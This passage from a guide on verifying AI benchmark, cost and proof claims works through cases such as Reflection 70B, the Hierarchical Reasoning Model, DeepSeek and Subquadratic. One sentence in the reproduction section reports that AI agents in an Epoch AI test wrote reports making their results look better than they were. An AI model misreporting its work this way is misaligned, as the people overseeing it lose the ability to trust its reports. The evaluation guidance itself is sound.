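5. Which baseline? It should be the strongest existing system that the claimant could have used, run again on the same questions.
6. Has anyone else run it? The best answer names a person with no stake in the result who used questions the claimant had never seen.

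## What should the claimant hand over, and what does checking it cost?

A claimant can give good answers to all six questions about a benchmark score and still be wrong, so the judge also needs something to run or read. Requests range from a file the claimant can send in an hour to a second training run that costs millions, and each rules out a different way the claim could be false. It makes sense to start with the requests that take the least time and money, and stop when another check couldn't change the decision. A judge who asks a stranger for everything at once may scare off someone honest, or receive more training code than anyone has time to run.

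| Request | Typical cost | What it rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and evaluation script | An hour for the claimant, a few hours of reading | A claim that shifts after each bad result, and visible scoring bugs | The scores may be invented |
| Access to run the system | A day, plus the computing bill | Invented scores | A person or another company's model may be answering |
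| Weights | An upload and a rented machine | A secret substitute | The model may have trained on the test questions |
| Training code and data | Days of tidying, days of reading | Test questions in the listed data | Other code or data may have produced the weights |
| Ablation | One more training run per part removed | A wrong explanation of a real result | The effect may appear in only one codebase |
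| Independent retraining | A few hundred dollars to several million | A lucky run or a missing ingredient | The gain may vanish at larger scale |

Every later check depends on the first row, because testing the wrong file proves nothing about the claim. The claimant should send a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's files that changes if anything in them changes. Anyone who later receives the weights can recompute the hash to check whether they have the same model. The claimant should also send the model's raw answers to the benchmark questions, so that a reviewer can mark them with different code without running the model.

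Weights are much stronger evidence than access because outsiders can inspect them. Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, mentions Llama 3-V, a vision model that Stanford students released in 2024. Within a week, people discovered that the students had plagiarised it from a Tsinghua University model.

Ablations take more compute than they seem to, because removing a part usually means training the system again without it. Testing five parts this way takes five more runs. The claimant should first test the part the announcement is named after.

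### Reflection 70B

Reflection 70B's developers supplied most of these things, but late and in the wrong order. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer posted a chart of benchmark scores and credited "reflection tuning", which trains a model to check its reasoning and correct mistakes before it answers. He told VentureBeat (2024) that his team had trained five versions in three weeks. VentureBeat published his scores without testing the model, and later explained that it had lacked the time and resources to do so.

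Because the weights were public, outsiders could test the claim, and it quickly failed. On 7 September Artificial Analysis reported that Reflection 70B scored the same on MMLU as Llama 3 70B, and well below the newer Llama 3.1 70B that Shumer said he had started from. VentureBeat reported that someone else compared the models and concluded that Reflection 70B was a variant of the older Llama. Artificial Analysis also ran an ablation that took very little work. It gave several other models the standing instructions that supposedly produced the gains, and they made no difference, according to Air Street Press.

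Shumer replied that an upload error had mixed the weights of several models. He gave selected testers a private interface to what he said was the correct version. Artificial Analysis got better scores from it, though still below the announced ones, and said it couldn't verify what it was testing. The Decoder reported that the new weights released afterward did significantly worse than the private interface. People using a hosted version found signs that Claude was answering their questions. Air Street Press says that after they pointed this out, the model behind the interface seemed to switch between Claude, two versions of GPT-4o and a Llama model.

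On 10 September Shumer apologised for getting ahead of himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data and run the private interface, admitted he couldn't reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. Shumer was an investor in Glaive and hadn't mentioned the investment at the launch.

Chaudhary published a post-mortem nearly a month after the launch, along with weights, training data and code. He blamed a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an outside service. VentureBeat lists the old and new scores.

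| Benchmark | Announced (%) | Corrected (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9 | 90.9 | +1.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3 | 55.6 | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91.0 | 89.0 | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7 | 70.8 | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2 | 95.2 | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1 | 87.6 | −2.5 |

The bug is a believable explanation for the mathematics scores, but not for the low MMLU score from Artificial Analysis that started the argument. Chaudhary's corrected MMLU figure is a point higher than the announced one. Only the botched upload could explain the low score, and the evidence for the botched upload was Shumer's word.

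Yuchen Jin, whose firm Hyperbolic had hosted the model, noticed that at least four of the original scores had changed, although Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two. A Reddit user raised a more serious concern, that a month was long enough to train a new model that sometimes calls itself Claude and so make the earlier suspicious answers look innocent. Nothing released in October could rule that out, but a hash published on 5 September could have ruled it out by showing that the October model already existed at the launch.

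Shumer eventually conceded that the model hadn't reached the reported scores. Outsiders still can't tell whether this was fraud or a rushed launch by people who believed the scores. A funder didn't need to know, because two days after the announcement the public weights were already performing worse than a free alternative.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The reported score for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model was roughly right, but the explanation for it was mostly wrong. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore laboratory Sapient, reports a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, which ARC Prize quotes as 41%. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, scored 34.5%. Wang's network has a slow module that plans and a fast module that works out details, and the two take turns updating a shared internal state. The team attributed the score to this brain-inspired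 hierarchy.

ARC Prize ran the system on 100 hidden tasks, and it scored 32%. The run took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50. This included training, because the model can attempt only puzzles whose worked examples it has trained on. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 2%, which ARC Prize didn't consider meaningful progress.

ARC Prize had never matched its public and hidden tasks for difficulty, and it put the nine-point drop between them at the high end of normal. Chance could also explain some of the drop, since a score of 32% on 100 tasks has a standard error of nearly 5 points. ARC Prize would have expected a model fitted to the public tasks to score 10% or less on the hidden ones.

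ARC Prize then replaced the system's two modules with a plain transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of the original.

Most of the performance came from a loop that the paper barely described. After each attempt, the system feeds its answer back in and either refines it or stops. One refinement raised the score by 13 points compared with none, and eight passes doubled it. The loop helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes gained more than 15 points even when it answered in a single pass.

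The original paper's baseline, a network of the same size that predicted answers directly, scored 21%, so the new design appeared to add about 19 points. But according to *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), the Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored only 19% when trained without repeated refinement. The baseline therefore probably lacked that refinement, so the comparison changed both the design and the training procedure. Jolicoeur-Martineau also criticizes the paper for having no ablation table and relying on arguments from biology, which made it hard to tell which parts helped.

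Other groups reached similar conclusions cheaply. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The simpler model did as well or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). At $2 per GPU-hour, both runs would cost about $12 in total.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a transformer with a loop but no hierarchy slightly beat the original hierarchical model at solving whole Sudoku puzzles, while networks without a refinement loop did far worse. They also found that the two modules specialise, as Wang's team claimed. In Sudoku the slow module holds the emerging solution, and in mazes the fast one carries most of the unfinished path. But the model doesn't need separate modules to reach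 its score.

Jolicoeur-Martineau, who works at a Samsung laboratory in Montreal, kept the loop and dropped the hierarchy, the second network and the biological rationale. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model won ARC Prize's $50,000 top paper award for 2025. It scored 45% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with about a quarter as many parameters as Wang's network. Anyone who had funded Wang's project to develop the hierarchy would have paid for a part that the smaller model did not need.

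The paper also has the kind of ablation table that a reviewer should ask for. The full system solves 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Using two networks instead of one lowers this to 82.4%, and going back to the original model's training shortcut, which learns only from the last steps of each pass, lowers it to 56.5%. The second result partly revises ARC Prize's analysis, which had found little benefit from the repeated steps within each pass. Those steps helped a great deal once the model learned from all of them. An ablation measures what a part adds in one implementation, so a small effect is weaker evidence against the idea behind the part than against that implementation of it.

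### DeepSeek and the cost of training

Outsiders who have a model's weights can measure what it can do, but not how much it cost to make. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had grown out of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1 with open weights. The claimed training cost of about $6 million shocked investors.

People soon agreed about R1's performance. Epoch AI (2025) judged it to be about level with OpenAI's o1. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the cost figure wrong, but said R1 was a very good model and that they weren't disputing its quality.

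The $6 million referred to V3, the base model that DeepSeek had turned into R1. Epoch AI reconstructed the figure from DeepSeek's technical report, which described training on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with 2,048 GPUs that took 3.7 days to process each trillion. That makes about 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 an hour. Epoch also calculated how much arithmetic a network of V3's design would need for that much data, and found that the GPUs could easily have done it in the claimed time, running at only about 23% of their top speed. Epoch found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost. But the amount of training data came from DeepSeek's own report, and nobody can determine it from the weights.

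Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. This is compatible with Epoch's figure, because $5.3 million covers only the GPU time of a single successful run. As Fortune (2025) noted, DeepSeek stated in its paper that its figure left out earlier research and ablation experiments, but many readers took it for the cost of building such a model from scratch.

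Epoch also estimated that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million, though DeepSeek hadn't published every setting the calculation needed. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000 in a *Nature* article, CTV News reported. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that this excludes the cost of V3, which outside estimates put at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. If DeepSeek's number is right, Epoch's careful estimate was more than three times too high, even though Epoch had the weights and the paper.

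For a cost claim, a judge should ask for a list of every training run, including the failures, with the hardware, hours and price of each. Billing records from a cloud provider are even better. The list should show staff and exploratory work separately, so that nobody compares one group's final run with another's whole budget. For a small model, the judge can also rerun the first day of training and compare the speed and error with the claimant's log.

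### Proofs

Air Street Press suggested that early promoters of Reflection 70B should have asked who the team was, how much money it had and what it had published. Those questions would have cast as much doubt on Liam Price as on Shumer. A judge doesn't need to ask them about a proof, because checking it can take minutes, whoever sends it, even if finding it took decades.

Erdős problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another (the primes are one example). Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The core of the argument is less than a page long. Castelvecchi reports that people who had worked on the problem had usually begun by translating it into probability theory, while the model kept to Erdős's own terms. Price's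 collaborator Kevin Barreto then used software from the startup Math, Inc. to translate the proof into Lean, which certified it.

Price and Barreto routinely send ChatGPT's solutions back to it and ask it to look for errors until it finds none. This is sensible before bothering anyone else, but it gives a reviewer only weak evidence that a solution is correct, since language models miss many mistakes and report some that aren't there.

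In May 2026, software still rarely translated a new proof into Lean without help, because much of mathematics was difficult to express in it. First Proof, a test published that February, consisted of research questions whose answers were known only to the specialists who set them, and anyone could submit AI solutions. Only one solution was verified in Lean, and in May nobody yet knew whether some of the others were right. By August, Epoch AI could require Lean proofs for all 68 of Bloom's Erdős problems.

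Even after Lean accepts a proof, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, as with Snyder's version of Problem 123. That requires understanding the problem but not the proof. Four checks cover most of it:

1. Compare the theorem with a formal statement that someone else wrote before the proof existed, if there is one.
2. Read every definition the claimant added. If the file defines a primitive set as a finite one, for instance, the theorem says nothing about the primes.
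3. Have Lean list the assumptions that the proof relies on. Lean allows a placeholder where a step is missing, and the placeholder shows up in this list.
4. Ask for a proof of something obvious, such as that the primes satisfy the file's definition of a primitive set. If no set can satisfy the theorem's conditions, the theorem is true but empty.

David Bessis, a former mathematician quoted by Physics World, objects that people often can't read machine-checked proofs and so learn little from them. François Charton, an engineer at the startup AxiomMath, replies that software can translate the formal proofs back into ordinary mathematics. Their disagreement matters to a funder deciding what a result is worth, but doesn't affect whether the result is true.

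Outsiders also send in proofs that their AI design is safe. Lean can check a proof that a system satisfies a formal definition of "aligned", but almost all of the difficulty is in finding a good definition and establishing whether a real trained network behaves like the mathematical object in the theorem.

### How often reproduction works

A failed attempt to reproduce a result is weaker evidence against it than people tend to assume, because attempts on published work often fail too. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to replicate 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017, writing his own code for each, and succeeded with 63.5%. He also contacted the authors for 50 papers. He replicated 22 of the 26 whose authors replied and only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't.

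Raff was one person choosing papers that interested him, and the field now shares code far more often. Still, his rate affects how much a failed retraining should count against the unknown developer whose claim had a 38% chance of being true after a hidden test. That example assumed that 80% of true claims survive an independent retraining, so a failure lowered the probability to 12%. At Raff's rate, a failure would lower it only to about 20%. Before counting a failure against a claimant, the tester should send them the error messages and allow a week for an answer.

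AI agents have made part of this work much easier. CORE-Bench, which Zachary Siegel, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. The best agent at the time completed 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 completed 78%, or 95% after the organisers corrected grading errors, and the organisers declared the benchmark solved.

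Replicating a result from the paper alone is harder than rerunning the code. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers without the original code. The best agent earned 21% of the available credit, and a 12-hour attempt with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 per paper. Doctoral-level researchers who tried three of the papers earned 41% after 48 hours. Agents have since become much stronger, so the scores are out of date, but rebuilding a method is probably still harder than rerunning code.

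In late 2026 a judge can therefore hand a claimant's code to an agent before any person spends an afternoon on it. The agent should work on an isolated machine, since a stranger's code may be malicious. The judge should read the logs as well as the summary, because the models in Epoch AI's research test wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. If the agent can't get the code running in a few hours, the most likely cause is a missing file or an undocumented step, which the claimant can usually fix in a day.

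### Trade secrets

Some claimants will refuse to hand over their weights or code, and they can have good reasons. Publishing a trade secret normally ends its legal protection, but showing it to someone under a confidentiality agreement normally doesn't. A claimant who says only that a system performs well can fairly keep the method private and let others test the system, but one who wants money to develop the method has to let at least one competent person see it, because developers can be sincerely mistaken about why their system works.

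Disclosing a success rate doesn't reveal how a system works, so if a claimant calls the rate a trade secret, as Nate's founder allegedly did, the reviewer should assume the number is bad.

Several arrangements protect a real secret:

- The claimant copies the weights onto a machine that the tester controls, with the network off. The tester runs the hidden questions, and both sides watch the files being deleted.
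- Both sides agree on a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the code and answers a short written list of questions, such as whether the training data include the benchmark.
- If only a private interface is available, the tester saves a few hundred answers with the randomness turned down. When the claimant releases weights, the tester puts the same questions to them. Answers that differ widely suggest a different model. Artificial Analysis planned a comparison of this sort for Reflection 70B.
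- The claimant trains the system with and without the secret ingredient and labels the two versions A and B. The tester scores both without knowing which is which, and learns how much the ingredient adds without learning what it is.

In the last arrangement, the claimant could train the plain version badly on purpose, so the tester should add a standard model that somebody else has tuned.

### Claimants who can't afford the computing

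For small models, a shortage of money is easy to fix. Training the Tiny Recursive Model for the ARC puzzles took about three days on four H100 GPUs, which costs under $600 at Epoch AI's price of $2 per GPU-hour. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a version that R. McGovern retrained in 48 hours on four such GPUs, for about $400 at the same price. It scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and, after further training during the contest, 6.67% on hidden ones. In the example of the developer whose method might bring a $2 million gain, retraining was worth up to $406,000 to the funder, so the funder should pay a bill of this size rather than leave it to the applicant.

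At DeepSeek's scale the same check would cost over $5 million, so hardly anyone can run it. The claimant can instead train three small models of increasing size, each alongside a well-tuned standard model. If the advantage shrinks as the models grow, it may well disappear at full size. A smaller version of the experiment can also be nearly as informative. Wang's team trained on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, but ARC Prize came within 4% of the best result with 30.

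An outsider can also choose a claim that takes little computing power to test. Isaac Liao's CompressARC, which took third place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards, has 76,000 parameters and scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1. It needs about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, so a reviewer with a gaming computer could test it on 100 puzzles in about a day and a half.

Jolicoeur-Martineau had computing support from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and a Canadian public body. Outsiders rarely have that kind of access, but a funder can offer them computing credits for one agreed experiment. Credits are harder to misuse than cash. ARC Prize checks some outside systems, provided they are open source and cost less than $10,000 to run.

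An engineer's time often costs more than the computing. Two days of work at $100 an hour come to $1,600, over ten times ARC Prize's bill for running the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. Even a claimant with no money can save the tester much of that time by sending a package that installs on a clean machine, runs with one command and prints the claimed number next to the measured one.

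## Who should run the tests?

Even a package that runs with one command needs somebody to run it. Claimants often announce that an "independent" firm has confirmed their results, but a test can be independent in some ways and not in others. A judge should ask:

- Who pays the tester?
- Who chooses the tests, including the rival systems and the number of questions?
- Who operates the system while it answers?
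- Who may publish a bad result?

Letting a developer hide bad results can do more damage than letting it pay for the tests, though people usually ask only about payment. In the example of the unknown developer, 80% of true claims and 4% of false ones pass the hidden test. Suppose the developer can hire three firms to run such tests, each with fresh questions, and publish only a pass. Then 99% of true claims and about 12% of false ones will produce at least one pass. The likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 9, so a published pass raises the claim's probability from 3% to 21% instead of 38%, even though all three firms did honest work.

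### Subquadratic, from May to December 2026

The startup Subquadratic says it has fixed a compute-heavy step in language models called attention, which works out which parts of a text are relevant to each other. Dense attention, the standard kind, compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Sparse attention compares only selected pairs. The hard part is choosing those pairs without first comparing them all.

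On 5 May Subquadratic announced $29 million in seed funding and a model called SubQ. According to *Miami startup Subquadratic claims 1,000x AI efficiency gain with SubQ model*, the company said a research version could read 12 million tokens at once, and that at this length its attention needed almost 1,000 times less computing than other leading models. One AI engineer wrote on X that SubQ was "either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer … or it's AI Theranos", The Next Web reported.

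Cuth (2026), in *Real company. Unverified claims*, sorted Subquadratic's launch figures by who had checked them. An outside firm that Subquadratic didn't name had confirmed that the version of its SubQ model meant for customers scored 65.9 on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can find several items in a long text. The research version's score of 83.0 was the company's own figure. GPT-5.5 scored 74, so SubQ beat it only with the unchecked score. Subquadratic had also run each rival model just once per setting, citing the expense.

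Cuth compared the launch with Magic.dev's. That startup announced a 100-million-token model in August 2024, also claimed a saving of about a thousandfold, and raised more than $500 million. By early 2026 there was no public evidence that anyone outside Magic.dev used the model.

On 11 May Appen, a firm that supplies training data and tests other companies' models, published its first results on the startup Subquadratic. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, found that the startup's attention code ran 56 times faster at 1 million tokens than FlashAttention-2, a fast implementation of dense attention. When the text grew eightfold, the running time grew 7.95-fold, almost exactly linearly. The model found every hidden fact in texts of 128,000 tokens, but scored 68% on a harder task with eight competing keys. Appen published that weak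 score, though its summary adds that every architecture tends to struggle on that task.

Appen ran the benchmarks by sending questions to Subquadratic's servers and never held the model's weights. For the speed tests, it reviewed and ran the key algorithm code. An earlier version of Appen's *Technical Benchmark Brief* said that Appen had access only through the servers, which could hardly have been enough to time one component of a model. Both versions say Appen worked with full independence, but the summary doesn't say whether Subquadratic could have blocked an unfavorable report.

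Three days later, Subquadratic announced a second evaluator in *We're Partnering with LayerLens to Evaluate SubQ* (2026). It promised public results for individual test questions and a report that included the model's limitations. LayerLens (2026) added that Subquadratic would use LayerLens's enterprise product to test future models, which gives LayerLens a reason to keep Subquadratic as a customer. A funder can ask for the promised report.

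On 16 June Subquadratic released a technical report on a new model, SubQ 1.1 Small, along with more results from Appen. Subquadratic chose the two long-context tests itself, according to its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). One of them, needle-in-a-haystack, hides a single fact in a long text. According to Chroma, a company that makes search databases, this test measures only a narrow ability to find matching words, and models typically do well on it.

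The announcement credited SubQ 1.1 Small with near-perfect scores at 1, 2, 6 and 12 million tokens. But Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani (2026) state in *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* that a "nano variant" produced the results at 6 and 12 million. Those scores were 98%, or 49 of 50 questions right, which fits a true rate as low as 89%. The startup had built the model by putting its own attention method into another developer's open-weights model. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the company might have made something useful but said the evidence didn't yet justify its claim to have solved the attention problem. Only a handful of people had access at that point.

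Subquadratic opened a model called Savant to the public on 2 December, with a limit of 4 million tokens. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, asked why Savant didn't offer the 12 million promised in May. Alex Whedon, a co-founder and now chief executive, said that customers needed time to adjust to such long inputs and that the company wanted their feedback before going further.

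### What outsiders can check now

Anyone with an account can now test whether Savant finds information in 4 million tokens. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 92.6% on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks. At 4 million tokens per question, a run with 100 questions per task, the number Appen used, takes 5.2 billion tokens and costs about $520 at the price on Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* page. A tester can also sign up under an unfamiliar name to avoid special treatment.

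Subquadratic's comparison table lacks other companies' scores in the rows that matter most. It marks four rival models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as "not reported" for RULER at 4 million tokens and for LongBench V2, which uses texts of up to 2 million. The rivals accept only 1 million tokens, so some of these gaps are unavoidable. But Subquadratic could have run all five models on RULER at 1 million, or given the rivals a search tool for the longer texts, as customers do today to get round the limit.

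The results are less dramatic in the rows that include rivals' scores. Savant leads on one test of reasoning across documents, 0.3 points ahead of GPT-6 Luna. It trails Claude Sonnet 5.5 on financial documents, coding and science questions, though its input tokens cost a twentieth as much. Customers can check that price, but not whether it covers the company's costs.

The reduction in computation is harder to check from outside the project. Dense attention wastes more computation as texts get longer, so the reduction grows with length even if the method stays the same. Two reported reductions are therefore comparable only if they were measured on texts of the same length.

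| Context length (tokens) | Saving measured by Appen, May | Saving reported by Subquadratic, December |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 7.9× | 23× |
| 512,000 | 31.5× | 72× |
| 1 million | 62.8× | 114× |
| 2 million | not measured | 266× |
| 4 million | not measured | 575× |

At 1 million tokens, the saving rose from 62.8 times in May to 114 times in December, so the method became about 1.8 times as efficient if both figures are right. December's headline figure of 575 is for 4 million tokens, so comparing it with May's 62.8 would wrongly suggest a ninefold improvement. The headline figure fell from almost 1,000 in May because the length fell from 12 million tokens to 4 million, not because the method got worse. If the December saving kept growing in proportion to length, it would reach about 1,700 at 12 million.

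The baselines also differ. Appen counted about 9 quadrillion operations for dense attention at 1 million tokens, while Subquadratic's June chart showed 252 quadrillion per layer. The ratio can still be right if both sides use the same settings, but a reviewer should ask for those settings. The company's website also labels the dense curve "Frontier Models", although DeepSeek already uses a form of sparse attention.

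All these figures are for attention alone, and the 56-fold speed-up applies to a single layer. If attention took 90% of a model's running time, making it 56 times faster would make the whole model about 8.6 times faster.

People outside the company can get indirect evidence of how Savant's computation grows with input length by timing its answers. The company says the first token arrives after 10.28 seconds for a 1-million-token input and 45 seconds for 4 million tokens, about 4.4 times as long. If the time grew quadratically, the longer input would take about 164 seconds. This evidence is weaker than timing the code, because the company could use more chips for longer requests.

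The only evidence for the 12-million-token context is still the company's own claim and the 50 questions Appen put to the nano variant. Appen reviewed the key algorithm code, but Subquadratic calls the algorithm proprietary, so the public can't inspect how it chooses pairs of tokens.

### Results that Subquadratic didn't commission

Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on its own initiative, has measured a different Subquadratic product, Snap, which picks from a fixed set of answers and gives a probability for each. *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) ranks it first, one point ahead of two rivals. The article also explains that Snap's gain on one test came from declining more questions, which a company would probably leave out of its own announcement. Snap attempted 22% of the questions, down from 50%, and its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%.

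Snap accepts up to 384,000 tokens, so this ranking doesn't test the claims about millions of tokens. But it makes the "AI Theranos" comparison less plausible, because a company with no working technology is unlikely to top an outside ranking.

Evidence about the general idea has also improved. Millidge (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, describes a method from the AI company Zyphra that arranges summaries of a text in a tree, so that the model can search from the top down instead of comparing every part of the text with every other part. The paper reports that computation grows more slowly than quadratically with the length of the text, though faster than linearly, and that existing models keep their performance after a short retraining. This makes it more likely that somebody could do what Subquadratic says it has done. Other groups can also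 rebuild Zyphra's method from the paper, which they can't do with Subquadratic's because the startup has so far kept it secret.

### ARC Prize Verified

ARC Prize controls more of the test than Appen did. Through its ARC Prize Verified programme, it runs other people's systems on hidden puzzles under published rules. It started the programme because developers and third parties used different prompts and sets of tasks, so nobody could compare the scores they reported.

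ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires outside submissions to be open source, including everything needed to run the system, not just the weights. A submission must start from a notebook on Kaggle (a website for data science contests), finish within 12 hours, and cost at most $10,000 to run. There is no limit on what the developer spent on training beforehand. Staff read the code to check that it doesn't record the puzzles or contact unknown services, then swap in the hidden set and run it once.

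ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the gap between the public and hidden results is at most 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's drop of about nine points on ARC-AGI-1 would just have passed.

The 3-point limit on the gap between the two scores looks too strict. If a system solves 20% of such puzzles and each set has 120 of them, chance alone would put its scores more than 3 points apart over half the time. An honest outsider could fail this check by chance, so averaging several runs or widening the limit for small sets would be fairer.

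The hidden set isn't perfectly secret, because when a system calls a commercial model, the puzzles go to that model's provider. ARC Prize requires those providers to agree not to keep the data, but it still expects some leakage over time and replaces the benchmark about once a year. It decides the annual contest with a separate set that very few people can see.

ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies whose models it ranks, and five gave money when the programme began. Under its policy, donors can't delay or edit results, and board members and staff with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about it. It publishes results within 30 days of finishing a test, or within 30 days of the model's release if the model wasn't public when tested. A panel of outside academics reviews the rules but not each result. An evaluator that has donors but follows these rules is safer than one that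 has no donors but lets the claimant see the report before publication.

### Other evaluators

The available testers differ a lot in speed, cost and conflicts of interest.

| Tester | Speed | Cost of testing | Conflict to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appen, for Subquadratic | First report six days after launch | The claimant's expense | The claimant is the client |
| ARC Prize | Runs finish in 12 hours, results within 30 days | Up to $10,000 a run | Donations from companies it ranks |
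| Artificial Analysis | Two days for Reflection 70B | $14 to $859 per million decision tasks | Some tests come from companies with models to sell |
| Epoch AI | Up to 72 hours per attempt on an Erdős problem | About $20,000 for its Erdős test | OpenAI funded FrontierMath |
| Volunteers | Days, if the claim interests them | Their own money or donated credits | Credits from companies that sell access to models |

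Artificial Analysis publishes its methods and runs its tests itself. It is venture-backed, and Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) names Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as early investors. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data in its Decision Index from 25% to 45% to make gaming harder. But 15% of the index is adapted from a test by TypeSafe, which Artificial Analysis also ranks. Its cyber defence index uses benchmarks that partner companies contributed, and the launch partners Artificial Analysis (2026) lists include IBM and NVIDIA, which make their own models. An outside ranking can therefore be free of the claimant's influence and still measure what a rival chose to measure.

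Epoch AI describes its settings in detail, including the compromises. When it changed a rule in one of its game-playing benchmarks, it reran only three of the older models and explained why it expected the others' scores to hold. Nobody was paying for a fresh comparison, and this kind of saving is normal.

Volunteers can be quick and very well informed about one narrow subject, but they may need help paying to test expensive models. Dillon Uzar runs Context Arena, a site that tests models on a version of MRCR v2, the same kind of retrieval test on which Subquadratic's two launch scores were 17 points apart. Uzar (2026) thanked OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, for the credits to run Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. The Next Web repeats Subquadratic's estimate that one long-context test costs about $2,600 on Anthropic's top model and $8 on SubQ. If that is right,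 a volunteer could easily afford to test the startup's model but not the Anthropic model it should be compared with.

### How an unknown project gets tested

Subquadratic could hire Appen because it had $29 million and a widely debated launch. Most outsiders have neither, and the evaluators they want to attract choose what to test.

ARC Prize says openly that it doesn't verify submissions by default and that its board picks the claims to pursue. Developers can post scores on a separate community leaderboard after a light review, and staff may select a few that look extraordinary for testing. ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model partly because it was popular. Favoring popular claims makes sense for a small nonprofit, since an error that millions of people have read does more harm than an obscure one. But it also rewards exaggeration, because an outsider who reports a three-point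 gain is less likely to have the claim tested than one who announces a breakthrough.

Startups that sell access to a closed model face another barrier. ARC Prize normally tests a commercial service only if it earns more than $10 million a month, on the reasoning that a company with that many customers has to do well on more than one benchmark. Newly launched startups rarely earn that much, and a closed model can't use the open-source route. Their best option is probably to leave weights or code with a tester under a confidentiality agreement, as Subquadratic did with part of its code.

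Contests are the fairest way for outsiders to get their claims tested, because the organisers test everyone who enters. Any of the 1,455 teams in ARC Prize's 2025 contest could get a score on hidden puzzles without first having to persuade anyone. But contests work only for claims that fit their tasks, and claims about cheaper training or longer context usually don't.

Outsiders can also get their models tested more easily where testing is cheap. The Decision Index ranks models from several small companies next to OpenAI's and Google's, and most decision models cost very little to run. A claimant with a general system might do better to first release a small model for one such category, which a volunteer or a ranking site can test in an afternoon. A good result makes people more willing to spend money on the larger claim.

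Funders could do the most to help, since they have the money and need the answer. After a first reading, a funder could pay for the test and let a specialist choose the questions and run the system on the specialist's own machine. The contract should let the claimant correct factual errors in the report but not delay or withdraw it. If the claimant refuses that last condition, the funder should ask why. Protecting a trade secret is a fair reason, and the report can do that by leaving out the secret details while still publishing the score.

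A group of funders could also choose some claims to test by lottery. Any claim would qualify if its package ran with one command and its developers had stated in advance what score would count as failure. Each test would cost about $2,100, assuming $500 of computing and two days of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, so a hundred would cost about $210,000. A project nobody had heard of would have the same chance of being tested as one with 4 million views. The results would also help funders estimate how often outsiders' claims hold up, at least among claims that meet those two conditions.

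## What does each kind of mistake cost?

Even careful testing will produce some wrong verdicts, so the probability a funder should require before paying depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Real cases give some idea of that harm.

### Three famous rejections

Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. It shaped much of the language technology that followed. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues at Google posted the first paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, on arXiv on 16 January 2013. ICLR's reviewers gave it "strong reject" ratings, according to *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, a post by lelecao on a forum about peer review.

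The rejection was milder than that suggests. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview* counts 67 submissions, of which the conference accepted 23, sent 32 to its workshop and rejected 12. Mikolov and colleagues got a workshop poster. That December, NeurIPS published their follow-up, which one of its reviewers had called "a good paper". The follow-up won the conference's Test of Time Award in 2023, though lelecao credits the award to the rejected paper. The delay before the work appeared at a main conference was therefore about eleven months. Anyone could read the first paper during that time, and the code came out in July.

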